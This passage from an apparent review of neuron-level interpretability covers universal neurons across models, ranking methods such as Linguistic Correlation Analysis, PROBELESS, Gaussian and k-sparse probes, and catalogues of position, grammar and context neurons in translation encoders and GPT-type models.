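
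The percentages in the table also depend heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share of universal neurons by almost five. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines where to set the threshold, and the journal version of their paper adds a graph of how the count changes with it. The widely quoted range of 1 to 5% counts only neurons that pass a fairly demanding test, and the other 95 to 99% may still have something in common across models.

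### Why important neurons can recur while most neurons do not

The translation researchers concluded that important neurons recur in different models, and the GPT-2 researchers that hardly any neurons do. The studies differ in several ways that affect the answer:

| | Bau and colleagues | Dalvi and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | LSTM hidden-state coordinate | LSTM hidden-state coordinate | MLP neuron |
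| Models | 18 | 3 per task | 5 per GPT-2 size |
| What varies | training sentences, target language | training sentences, starting weights | starting weights |
| Correlation | absolute | signed | signed |
| Rotated baseline | no | no | yes |
| Result | ranking | ranking | share above 0.5 |

The biggest difference between the two studies is that Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by their correlations across models, while Gurnee and colleagues counted the neurons that passed a threshold. Bau and colleagues showed that the neurons near the top of their ranking matter more to the translation than those near the bottom, but they did not report how many neurons recur. Every ranking has a top, however weak the correlations are, so their result would be possible even if only a handful of neurons had a close counterpart in another model. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1,253 neurons out of 98,304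 recur, but even this small share could still matter a lot to a model's predictions. Nandan and colleagues report that removing the universal neurons from GPT-2 small disrupts its predictions far more than removing the others.

For example, the tense neuron has a MaxCorr score of 0.69 because of its match in a single French model. Its best matches in the 14 other translation models have an average absolute correlation of only 0.45. It would therefore fail Gurnee and colleagues' test even if the rotated baseline were zero, although all these models evidently have a neuron that predicts tense well.

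Some of that shortfall comes from how varied the models were. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately changed only the seed, to make universal neurons as easy to find as possible. They expected larger changes to make models less alike, so they saw their result as a rough upper limit. Bau and colleagues' models differed in their training sentences and often in their target language. This makes close matches harder to find but more informative, because a neuron that recurs in both a French and a Chinese system is less likely to reflect a quirk of the training data.

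The choice between absolute and signed correlation also makes sense for each kind of network. In an LSTM, reversing the sign of a hidden-state coordinate and of the appropriate weights around it doesn't change what the network computes. Whether a tense neuron is positive for the present or for the past is therefore arbitrary, and a signed measure would have missed all its French and Russian counterparts. GeLU treats positive and negative inputs differently, so the signs of MLP neurons can't be reversed in this way. Dalvi and colleagues' signed formula is harder to justify, because their networks were LSTMs. With only two other models and randomly assigned signs, both counterparts of a neuron would have the opposite sign a quarter of the time, which would give the neuron an undeservedly low score.

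Two models can also represent the same feature without having matching neurons. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to features A and B, and a neuron in another model responds to A and C. If the three features are independent and equally strong, the correlation between the neurons is exactly 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline then puts the pair below the threshold, even though both models represent A. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) makes this point about the GPT-2 result, noting that universal features may be hidden when neurons respond to several features.

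Two studies tried to get round this with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Universality* (2024) applies the maximum-correlation measure to these units instead of neurons, citing Li, Bau and Gurnee and their colleagues as precedents. It compares Pythia with Mamba, a non-transformer language model, using dictionaries of 24,576 units per layer. According to the review, this study and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) both found highly similar units across models. The latter paper claims only that high correlations support a weak form of universality, in which models organise their features in similar ways but the features themselves may not be the same.

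Studies of whole layers have produced similar results. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) found that different pre-trained language models have similar representations but very different individual neurons. A combination of many neurons from one model could often reproduce a single neuron in another, as in Bau and colleagues' regression ranking. *Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities* (2024) reports much the same for speech models.

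Gurnee and colleagues count the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. This follows only if the right units would recur across models, and a neuron could have a clear role in one model without a counterpart in another. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, provide evidence for this possibility from image classifiers. They rotated the values in a trained layer just before the nonlinearity, froze the result, and retrained the later layers, but retraining did not restore the network's accuracy. When they repeated this for successive layers, accuracy was about as poor as if those layers had never been trained. Yet when they paired the neurons of two separately trained networks, the match was worse than between two untrained networks,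 except in the narrowest networks.

In these classifiers, the neuron axes are very important within each network, but they differ between training runs. If language models are similar, the low share of universal neurons is a strong argument against expecting one catalogue of neurons to describe every model, but a weaker one against studying the neurons of a particular model.

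## Finding the neurons that carry a given property

Comparing separately trained models can identify an important neuron, but not what the neuron responds to. A researcher studying a particular property, such as verb tense, can use text labeled for that property and rank one model's neurons by how well they predict the labels. There are several ranking methods, and they often produce different lists.

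### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

Dalvi and colleagues introduced Linguistic Correlation Analysis in the same 2018 paper as their cross-model ranking. They ran a trained translation encoder on 20,000 sentences and recorded the activation of each of its roughly 2,000 hidden-state coordinates on every word. Automatic taggers supplied labels such as "noun" or "past-tense verb". A logistic regression classifier then learned to predict the labels from the activations. It has one weight per neuron for each label, and it calculates the probability of label l as

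P(l | z) = exp(θₗ · z) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · z)

where z is the vector of activations on a word, θₗ is the list of weights for label l, and the sum runs over all labels k. Training minimises

−Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term shrinks as the classifier assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels. The other two terms, together called an elastic net, penalise large weights.

The λ₁ (lasso, or L1) penalty pushes most weights towards zero, so that a few neurons stand out. It deals badly with neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. The lasso penalty is 2 whether the weights are (2, 0) or (1, 1), so one of the neurons may drop out of the ranking by chance. The λ₂ (ridge, or L2) penalty is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so it favours sharing the weight. Dalvi and colleagues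 used both penalties because they expected some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups.

They set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech by about 0.6 percentage points compared with no penalties. Making λ₁ a hundred times larger would have lowered it by over ten more points.

To turn the weights into a ranking, the method ignores their signs and calculates each neuron's share of the total weight for each label. It then takes the fewest neurons that together hold a small percentage of a label's weight, does this for every label, and adds those neurons to the list. It repeats this with higher and higher percentages. The following weights are invented:

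| Neuron | Noun weight | Share | Verb weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| B | −5 | 25% | 1 | 10% |
| C | 3 | 15% | −4 | 40% |
| D | 1 | 5% | 3 | 30% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 2 | 20% |

At 10%, A alone holds enough of the noun weight and C alone holds enough of the verb weight, so they come first. At 50%, C no longer holds enough of the verb weight, so D is added. At 60%, A no longer holds enough of the noun weight, so B is added. E is added at 80%. The ranking is A, C, D, B, E.

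Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this procedure gives every label an equal share of the ranking, even if one label has ten important neurons and another has two. They instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across labels and got better results in early experiments. In the example, this puts B (an average of 3) ahead of D (an average of 2) because the noun weights are larger overall, a difference that is lost when weights are converted to percentages.

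### How good the ranking is

Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking by masking. They kept the trained classifier, set all but the top or bottom 10% of neurons to zero in the test data, and measured its accuracy again. They also trained new classifiers on the same small groups of neurons. These are some of the results for the translation models, in per cent:

| Labels | All neurons | Top 10%, masked | Bottom 10%, masked | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
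|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| French word forms | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 73.5 | 65.8 |

For English parts of speech, the masked classifier is 54 points more accurate with the top neurons than with the bottom ones. This gap exaggerates how much more information the top neurons carry, because neurons are ranked by the weights the classifier gives them. The bottom neurons have tiny weights, so when all the others are set to zero, the classifier can barely use them, however much information they carry. Retraining the classifier on each group is a fairer test, and there the difference is 8.5 points. The ranking does put more useful neurons first, but the ones it puts last are still quite useful.

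Dalvi and colleagues compared the accuracy with all neurons to a baseline that uses no neurons. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. On English parts of speech, it is correct 91.6% of the time, only 1.9 points less than the classifier with all 2,000 neurons. On French word forms, the classifier does worse than the baseline, with 88.0% against 89.5%, although the only exception the paper mentions is French parts of speech in the language model.

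An encoder's activations must identify each source word so that the decoder can translate it. A classifier that recognises words from the activations and learns their usual tags could therefore reach nearly 92% accuracy without any information about grammar. Similarly, a neuron that ranks high for verbs may respond to several common verbs rather than to verbs in general. Distinguishing these cases requires words like "supports", which is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but most words in running text nearly always have the same tag.

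The 1.9-point gain amounts to almost a quarter of the baseline's errors, so the neurons probably carry something beyond word identity. Some of the gain may come from words that weren't in the baseline's training data, because the classifier can tag them by their similarity to known words. The evidence is stronger for semantic tags, where the classifier beats the baseline by 5.9 points.

### The Gaussian probe

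Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, doubted that a classifier's weights are a reliable guide to what its neurons carry. Weights depend on the penalties, on correlations between neurons, and on scale. If someone halves a neuron's activations, for example, the classifier needs twice the weight to get the same effect. They proposed to choose neurons by how well a probe predicts the property from those neurons alone. For a set C of at most k neurons, the score is

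Σₙ log p(vₙ | h_C,n)

where vₙ is the correct value for word n, such as "past", h_C,n is the word's activations on the neurons in C, and the sum runs over words that the probe did not see in training.

There are too many possible sets of neurons to try them all. A greedy search instead picks the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the set. With an ordinary probe, however, each candidate set requires training a new one, so choosing 50 of BERT's 768 hidden-state dimensions would take about 38,400 probes for a single property.

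Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this by assuming that, for each value v of the property, the activations follow a multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution. The probe learns a vector of mean activations μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Bayes' rule then gives

p(v | h) ∝ p(v) · N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

The probe for neurons 3 and 7 alone uses entries 3 and 7 of each mean vector and the four entries of each covariance matrix that involve only those neurons. One round of training is therefore enough to evaluate any set of neurons. The greedy search is also unlikely to choose a neuron that duplicates an earlier choice, because that neuron would add almost no information.

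Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to 36 languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT and an older kind of word vector called fastText. Accuracy was again misleading. In Latin, the probe and a strategy of always guessing the most common value were both right slightly more than 65% of the time. The researchers therefore relied mainly on mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property. For Latin, it was close to zero.

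The method's main weakness is the Gaussian assumption. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two fastText dimensions that are informative about whether a Portuguese word is singular or plural, but the probe did not favour them because their joint distribution isn't Gaussian. The estimated information also fell after a certain number of dimensions, although adding a dimension can't reduce the true amount.

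### PROBELESS

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a ranking that requires no classifier, which they call PROBELESS. For each value z of a property, they calculate q(z), the average vector of all the words with that value. The scores are then

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, and r has one entry per neuron. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, this ranks neurons by the difference between their two averages. If a neuron has an average activation of 0.2 for masculine words, 0.5 for feminine words and 0.9 for neuter words, its score is 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.4.

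PROBELESS needs only averaging and sorting, so it is very fast, but it ignores how much a neuron's activation varies among words with the same property value. A neuron that averages 10 for singular words and 11 for plural words gets a score of 1, even if it routinely swings between 0 and 20. A neuron that is always close to 0 for singular words and always close to 0.5 for plural words scores only 0.5, though it predicts grammatical number much better. Neurons with unusually large activations therefore have an advantage unless one rescales the activations first.

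### Probe quality and ranking quality

Belinkov had helped develop Linguistic Correlation Analysis, and his paper with Antverg criticises how the field, including his own group, evaluated such methods. Researchers usually ranked neurons with a probe and then measured how accurately the same kind of probe could predict the property from the top k neurons. The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov identify is that this accuracy depends on both the ranking and the probe, so a high or low score may be due to the probe rather than the ranking.

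To separate the two, they gave a linear classifier and the Gaussian one the same seven rankings: one from each of the three methods, the same three in reverse order, and a random one. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and multilingual BERT layer, covering nine languages, 13 attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12. Each classifier used up to 150 of the 768 hidden-state dimensions.

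The accuracies fell into three patterns:

- **As expected.** In almost half of the configurations, all three rankings beat the random one, which in turn beat all the reversed ones.
- **Gaussian classifier ahead.** With enough neurons, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier was with its own ranking in the correct order.
- **Linear classifier ahead.** The Gaussian classifier soon failed, and the linear classifier beat it with a random or reversed ranking, even when the Gaussian classifier had its own ranking in the correct order.

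In about half of the configurations, then, someone who judged rankings by accuracy alone could prefer a deliberately bad ranking to a good one.

The Gaussian classifier succeeded partly by memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with a control task, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A classifier can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. With enough neurons, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in every configuration. Most of the part-of-speech configurations belonged to the second pattern, probably because pronouns, determiners and other function words are easy to memorise. This is the same problem as with the word-tag baseline.

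The Gaussian classifier failed where its main assumption did not hold, because few or none of the informative dimensions had a Gaussian distribution. Adding neurons sometimes made the classifier less accurate, in some cases worse than always guessing the most common value.

It makes more sense to compare rankings using the same classifier. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. PROBELESS usually came third in this comparison, although it was often the best at choosing neurons that the model uses rather than neurons that only encode the property.

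Despite the first pitfall, all three methods tend to put informative neurons first. For each classifier, a ranking in the correct order was significantly better than a random one, and a random one was better than a reversed one. However, the usual test can't establish whether one method ranks neurons better than another.

### k-sparse probing

Circuits researchers took up the problem in 2023, when Gurnee and colleagues introduced their sparse probes. They studied MLP neurons rather than hidden-state dimensions, looking for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features came from ten categories and included French text, Python code, past tense, and whether a name belongs to an athlete.

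A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Researchers had mostly ranked neurons one by one and taken the top k, but the best set may not consist of the individually best neurons. Comparing all possible sets quickly becomes impractical, because even one layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 MLP neurons, which can form about 1.4 billion groups of three.

Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. Adaptive thresholding starts by training a classifier with an elastic-net penalty on a large set of neurons. It keeps the neurons with the largest weights, trains a new classifier on those, and repeats this until only a few remain. Unlike Linguistic Correlation Analysis, it recalculates the weights after each cut. Optimal sparse probing uses an exact optimisation algorithm to find the best k neurons for a linear classifier and prove that no other set of k neurons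 would do better. This is feasible only when k is small.

They compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the examples a probe marks that really have the feature, and recall is the share of the examples with the feature that it marks. These are averages over features and models, using the best layer for each:

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time (seconds) |
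|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights with a lasso penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a feature that is either present or absent, PROBELESS is the same as taking the difference of means. This method is as good as any other for finding a single neuron, and almost two hundred times faster than optimal sparse probing. Methods that choose neurons jointly have a small advantage when selecting eight neurons.

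Optimal sparse probing addresses the part of the pitfall that concerns the ranking. It finds the set of k neurons with which the classifier performs best, so a low score can't be due to a poor choice of neurons. But the score still depends on the classifier. A different kind of probe might perform best with other neurons, and a property that a linear classifier can't extract will get a low score whichever neurons it uses. Gurnee and colleagues claim to address the problem only partially.

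The guarantee is also narrower in practice. To save time, the optimal method searched only the 50 neurons with the largest difference of means, so it could never find a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. It also had a one-minute time limit, which it often reached, especially for larger k. This may be why the lasso method scores slightly higher with eight neurons.

Sparsity also limits memorisation, because a probe with one neuron has only a weight and a threshold, too few parameters to memorise a list of words. But the neuron may respond to particular words, so the choice of examples matters. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the non-politician examples are other people's names, the probe may find a neuron that responds to politics in general, including "The Democratic Party". If they are random tokens, it may find a neuron that responds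 to any person's name.

Precision and recall can help identify mismatches between a feature and what a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the feature, or to several unrelated things. The reverse suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns instead of all French text.

### The NeuroX toolkit

The translation group's methods are available as free software. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, which dates from 2018 and offered three kinds of analysis. One ranked the neurons of a single model by statistics such as variance, another ranked them by their correlations with neurons in other models, and the third was Linguistic Correlation Analysis. Users could also see a neuron's activations on a text, list the words that activated it most, switch it off,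 or change its value and see the effect on the translation.

*NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) turned the toolkit into a more general Python library. The library runs several ranking methods through the same interface and includes tools for preparing data and evaluating results. According to the documentation, which QCRI still had online in August 2026, it can extract activations from any model in the "transformers" library. It can also rank neurons for one label or for all labels together.

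NeuroX seems to have remained a specialist tool. In February 2026, its page on the software index Ecosyste.ms, *NeuroX Toolkit*, listed 103 GitHub stars and 22 open issues.

### How far the methods agree

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods for ranking neurons, all in NeuroX, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. Three use the weights of a linear classifier with a lasso penalty, a ridge penalty or both. The version with both penalties is Linguistic Correlation Analysis. The other three methods are the Gaussian probe, PROBELESS and intersection over union (IoU). IoU compares the words on which a neuron's activation is above a threshold with the words that have the property. The score is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

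Fan and colleagues first showed that a classifier's high accuracy is weak evidence that its input dimensions were well chosen. They trained linear classifiers to recognise parts of speech from a limited number of BERT's hidden-state dimensions, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The classifiers averaged 92% accuracy with 100 randomly chosen dimensions and 96% with 100 chosen by PROBELESS.

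They therefore judged the methods by how far they agree, assuming that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. For parts of speech in BERT, PROBELESS and Linguistic Correlation Analysis shared up to 66% of their top neurons. Linguistic Correlation Analysis and the lasso shared up to 64%, while a random list shared less than 3% with any method. Only the pairs that agreed most reached the overlap of more than 60% that the paper's abstract reports for ranking methods in general. The ridge ranking shared at most 29% with any other method, PROBELESS and IoU shared at most 30%, and the Gaussian ranking overlapped little with any of them.

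PROBELESS agreed most with the other methods overall, and Fan and colleagues consider it the most reliable. But the six votes are not independent, because three come from the same classifier with different penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could skew the result. PROBELESS and the linear classifiers also use much the same criterion, selecting neurons whose values separate the classes, so some agreement between them is expected.

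A ranking can disagree with others and still be good. The Gaussian ranking had the lowest agreement score, yet Antverg and Belinkov found it the best for small sets of neurons. The Gaussian method's greedy search tends to pass over neurons that duplicate earlier choices, whereas PROBELESS scores each neuron separately and can rank all the duplicates highly, so two lists can have little in common even when they are equally informative.

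*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found even less agreement on which neurons distinguish machine-written from human text. It compared the neurons selected by a classifier with a lasso penalty to those selected by testing each neuron separately. The overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, was only 0.05 to 0.19. If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.19 means they share about a third of their neurons. The lists often differed in length, which lowers the overlap, but they were almost equally long for GPT-2 text.

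A lasso penalty doesn't always produce a short list of neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucination in medical language models, classifiers with this penalty kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons. A non-zero weight in such a classifier is weak evidence that a neuron specialises in the property.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight scoring methods without using a probe to evaluate them. It grouped the neurons each method selected, then tested whether removing a group changed the model's prediction and whether the prediction stayed the same when the group was kept but most other neurons in the same layers were removed. The methods that performed best combine the size of a neuron's activation with how sensitive the prediction is to that neuron. These scores measure a neuron's importance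 to a prediction rather than its relation to a labelled property, so the comparison doesn't show which method best finds the neurons for tense or number.

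## What individual neurons respond to

Translation researchers and circuits researchers have each published a catalogue of neurons with recognisable roles. The translation catalogue covers hidden-state coordinates in LSTM encoders, and the circuits catalogue covers MLP neurons in GPT-type models. Both include neurons that respond to position, particular words and grammar, but only circuits researchers looked for neurons that respond to the language or subject of a whole text.

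| What the neuron responds to | Translation encoders | GPT-type models |
|---|---|---|
| Position | up to 92% of variance | mostly in the first three layers |
| Current word | up to 96% of variance | the most common family in GPT2-medium |
| Letters or digits | approximate year neuron | neurons for 18 of 26 letters |
| Previous word | no search | mostly in layers 4 to 6 |
| Brackets and quotation marks | F1 of 0.37 to 0.76 | probes for LaTeX markup only |
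| Verb tense | F1 of 0.56 | neurons for verb forms |
| Noun-phrase boundaries | 64% to 79% accuracy | no label |
| Negation | list of top ten words | neurons for negation |
| Language, topic or type of document | no search | French, Go code, patents, medicine |

Where the table gives no score, the evidence is mostly a graph or a coloured passage for a few chosen neurons.

The variance figures show how much of a neuron's variation disappears once one knows the word's position or identity. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar score in their 2024 study of GPT-2. They ran several hundred automatic tests on universal neurons, each with a yes-or-no label such as "contains a digit", and calculated

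1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

where v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 for tokens with the property, and β is the share of such tokens. The score is 1 if the label fully determines the activation and 0 if it makes no difference.

This score depends on how common the property is. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on tokens with a property and 0 on all others, with a variance of 0.1 within each group. If 10% of tokens have the property, the score is 0.78. If only 1% do, it is 0.28, although the neuron separates the two groups equally well. A neuron that responds to a rare word can therefore be as selective as a position neuron and still get a much lower score.

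### Position

The clearest position neuron in the translation work is number 464 in an English-Spanish encoder. Bau and colleagues found that position explains 92% of its variance and word identity only 10%. Dalvi and colleagues show a neuron whose activation is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Their cross-model ranking and classifier for word position identified the same top position neurons.

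Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of GPT-type models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each MLP neuron was active. Some neurons were never active except at the first few positions of a text, whatever it was about, so the researchers searched for more neurons of this kind. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, a positional neuron is one with

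I(act; pos) = H(act) − H(act | pos) > 0.05

where act is whether the neuron is active, pos is the token's position from 1 to 2,048, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The left side is the mutual information between the two.

The threshold favours neurons that are active over long stretches. A neuron active at exactly the first ten positions depends entirely on position, but it is active so rarely that there is little uncertainty about its activity to reduce. Its mutual information is only about 0.045 bits, so it fails the test. A neuron active on 70% of tokens in the first half of the text and 30% in the second half scores about 0.12 bits and passes. The test may therefore miss some of the neurons that prompted the search.

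Voita and colleagues found that smaller models have sets of neurons that each indicate a range of positions, while larger models represent position less explicitly. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same procedure to GPT-2 and found neurons with many different positional patterns, concentrated in the first three layers.

Position neurons are one of the best-supported findings in both literatures, but the two define position slightly differently. The translation studies measured a word's place in its sentence. An LSTM's input doesn't include this information, so the network has to keep count as it processes the words. The GPT studies measured a token's place in the whole input, which may contain many sentences. GPT-2 already receives this information through a position embedding, so Gurnee and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that it also has position neurons.

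### Words, letters and phrases

Dalvi and colleagues list the ten words that most strongly activate each of three neurons in an English-French encoder. One list consists of the names of nine months and "presidential". Another contains "no", "not", "nothing", "neither" and similar words, but also "whether" and "appeal". The third contains only two-digit numbers. Such lists are a quick way to guess a neuron's role, but they include only its strongest responses, so they don't show whether the first neuron also responds to the other three months, or how often it responds moderately to unrelated words.

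Bau and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to months and another that responds to years such as "2015". The second neuron also responds to "7439th" and "10.15", so it seems to detect four digits rather than years. Their encoders build each word's vector from its characters, which makes such spelling patterns easy to detect.

The most common universal neurons in GPT2-medium are what Gurnee and colleagues call unigram neurons, which activate almost only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most are in the first two layers. A common word can correspond to four different tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether it has a space before it, and some neurons respond to only some of these variants. Another 105 neurons respond to the marker for the beginning of a text.

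Alphabet neurons respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. GPT-2 receives whole tokens rather than their spelling, so it must have learned from the training text which tokens begin with which letter.

Neurons can also respond to the previous token. Gurnee and colleagues came across one that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. They then repeated their unigram tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more such neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6.

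Some neurons in OPT respond to single tokens, and others to n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. According to *Neurons in Large Language Models*, larger models have more specialised n-gram neurons, and the gap is wider for longer n-grams. Each layer mostly covers n-grams that earlier layers don't.

Many of the other neurons in OPT's early layers appear to do nothing. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Some may respond to things too rare to appear in that text.

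### Grammar

Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that track brackets by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to the activations of single neurons and using it to predict whether a word is inside parentheses, brackets or quotation marks. The best neuron in each of the 15 translation models had an F1 score between 0.37 and 0.76. In 13 of the models, it scored at least 0.54 and the second-best neuron scored much lower. The other two models had no neuron that stood out.

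The second-best neurons scored between 0.25 and 0.44, which may be little better than guessing with no information. If 15% of words were inside brackets, for example, marking every word as inside would give an F1 score of 0.26. The gap between the best neuron and the rest is therefore good evidence that most of these encoders track brackets largely with one neuron.

The evidence for tense is weaker. One neuron in an English-Arabic model, with an F1 score of 0.56, is usually positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". It is also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", presumably because they end in "s". Bau and colleagues note that it responds correctly to "held", which has no "-ed" ending, and suggest that it uses context as well as spelling. But the encoder could have learned that "held" is a past form without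 using context. Verbs like "put", which look the same in both tenses, would be a better test.

In nine of the 15 translation models, the tense neuron's counterpart is the model's best predictor of tense. However, the best match in the auto-encoders has an absolute correlation of 0.33, which is stronger than four of the 14 matches in other translation models. This makes it less certain that tense neurons develop only in models that translate.

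Every translation model also has a neuron that helps to locate noun phrases. In one English-Spanish model, it is positive on the first word of a phrase and negative on later words, such as "Regional" in "the Regional Service Centre". Bau and colleagues used such neurons to classify words as beginning a noun phrase, continuing one, or falling outside any. The best neuron in each model was right 64% to 79% of the time. Bau and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, so it is hard to judge how good these results are.

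The differences between target languages are easier to interpret because all the encoders read English. Accuracy was 73% to 79% for models translating into Spanish or French, and 64% to 68% for those translating into Russian or Chinese. Russian and Chinese have no articles, so the start of an English noun phrase may matter less when translating into them.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT2-medium that respond to negation, plurals and verb forms, and these neurons are not concentrated in any part of the network. They note that their findings resemble the translation group's.

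Neurons that respond to a grammatical category can fit it loosely. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, one neuron responds to every passive verb but also to neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Another responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect a model to divide language into the categories that people find convenient.

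### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) also introduced context neurons, which respond to most tokens in a certain kind of text, such as French or Python code. They expected to find such neurons because knowing the kind of text helps predict almost every token, which could make it worth dedicating a whole neuron to.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses one-neuron probes to look for context neurons, which respond to a particular kind of text. Each probe is trained on a neuron's average activation over a passage, and the labels are nine European languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of training text. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would also have a high average on French passages, so the paper also checks the best neurons token by token. It reports neurons that respond to nearly all tokens in French, in Go code, or in US patent documents. Most context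 neurons are in the middle layers, and setting one to zero mainly worsens predictions in its own context.

These neurons may help the model distinguish different uses of the same token. Many programming languages use the word "return", for example, but one neuron in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to it only in Go code.

Exceptions also help show what a neuron responds to. Many code neurons do not activate on comments, and the French neuron responds to French names in other languages. Neurons that seemed to recognise particular kinds of athlete turned out to respond to any word connected with that athlete's sport, except the ice hockey neuron, which appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

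The 2024 study found more neurons of this type in GPT2-medium, all of them universal. They include neurons for medical text and for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many others that respond to any non-English text.

The translation studies don't provide evidence for or against context neurons. The encoders that Bau and colleagues studied processed only English UN documents, so a neuron for English or for official documents would always have been active and would have given the decoder no information. The encoders could still have had neurons for topics such as trade or refugees, but nobody looked for them.

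### The same neurons in different languages

A multilingual model could have separate neurons for the plural in each language or reuse the same ones. One way to find out is to list, for each of two languages, the hidden-state dimensions that best predict whether a word is singular or plural, and count how many are on both lists. Two random lists of 100 from multilingual BERT's 768 dimensions would share about 13.

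A much larger overlap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but it could have several explanations. Spanish and French, for example, both usually form the plural with "-s", and multilingual BERT uses one vocabulary of word pieces for all its languages, so some of the shared dimensions may track spelling. Dimensions with unusually large values can also rank high for many properties, in which case even unrelated properties would share more than 13 dimensions.

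*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak et al., 2022) compared 43 languages across 14 grammatical categories and found significant overlap in the dimensions they use. The amount of overlap depended on the category, how closely related the languages were, and how much training text the model had for them. Multilingual encoders therefore seem to reuse some dimensions for grammar, though not equally for all languages. This is compatible with French neurons, because a model can use one neuron to identify the language and others for shared grammar.

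### How the labels shaped the catalogues

Bau et al. and Gurnee et al. (2024) both found neurons for grammar partly because both had labels for it. They produced many of these labels with the same program, spaCy. In the 2023 study, 67 of the 157 labels concerned parts of speech, grammatical relations or word forms. The agreement between the catalogues shows that very different networks contain neurons for grammar, but not that most neurons respond to grammar.

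A description of a neuron can also score well on a set of labels and still be wrong. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of its other activations were on section headings. The test had compared titles with random tokens, and so few of those were in headings that they barely affected the score.

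Researchers found some neurons only because they looked at activations without a label in mind. Two examples are the comma neuron and Bau and colleagues' neuron for numbers at the start of a sentence, which seems to detect list items. Gurnee and colleagues say that their topic labels leave many interpretable neurons uncategorised.

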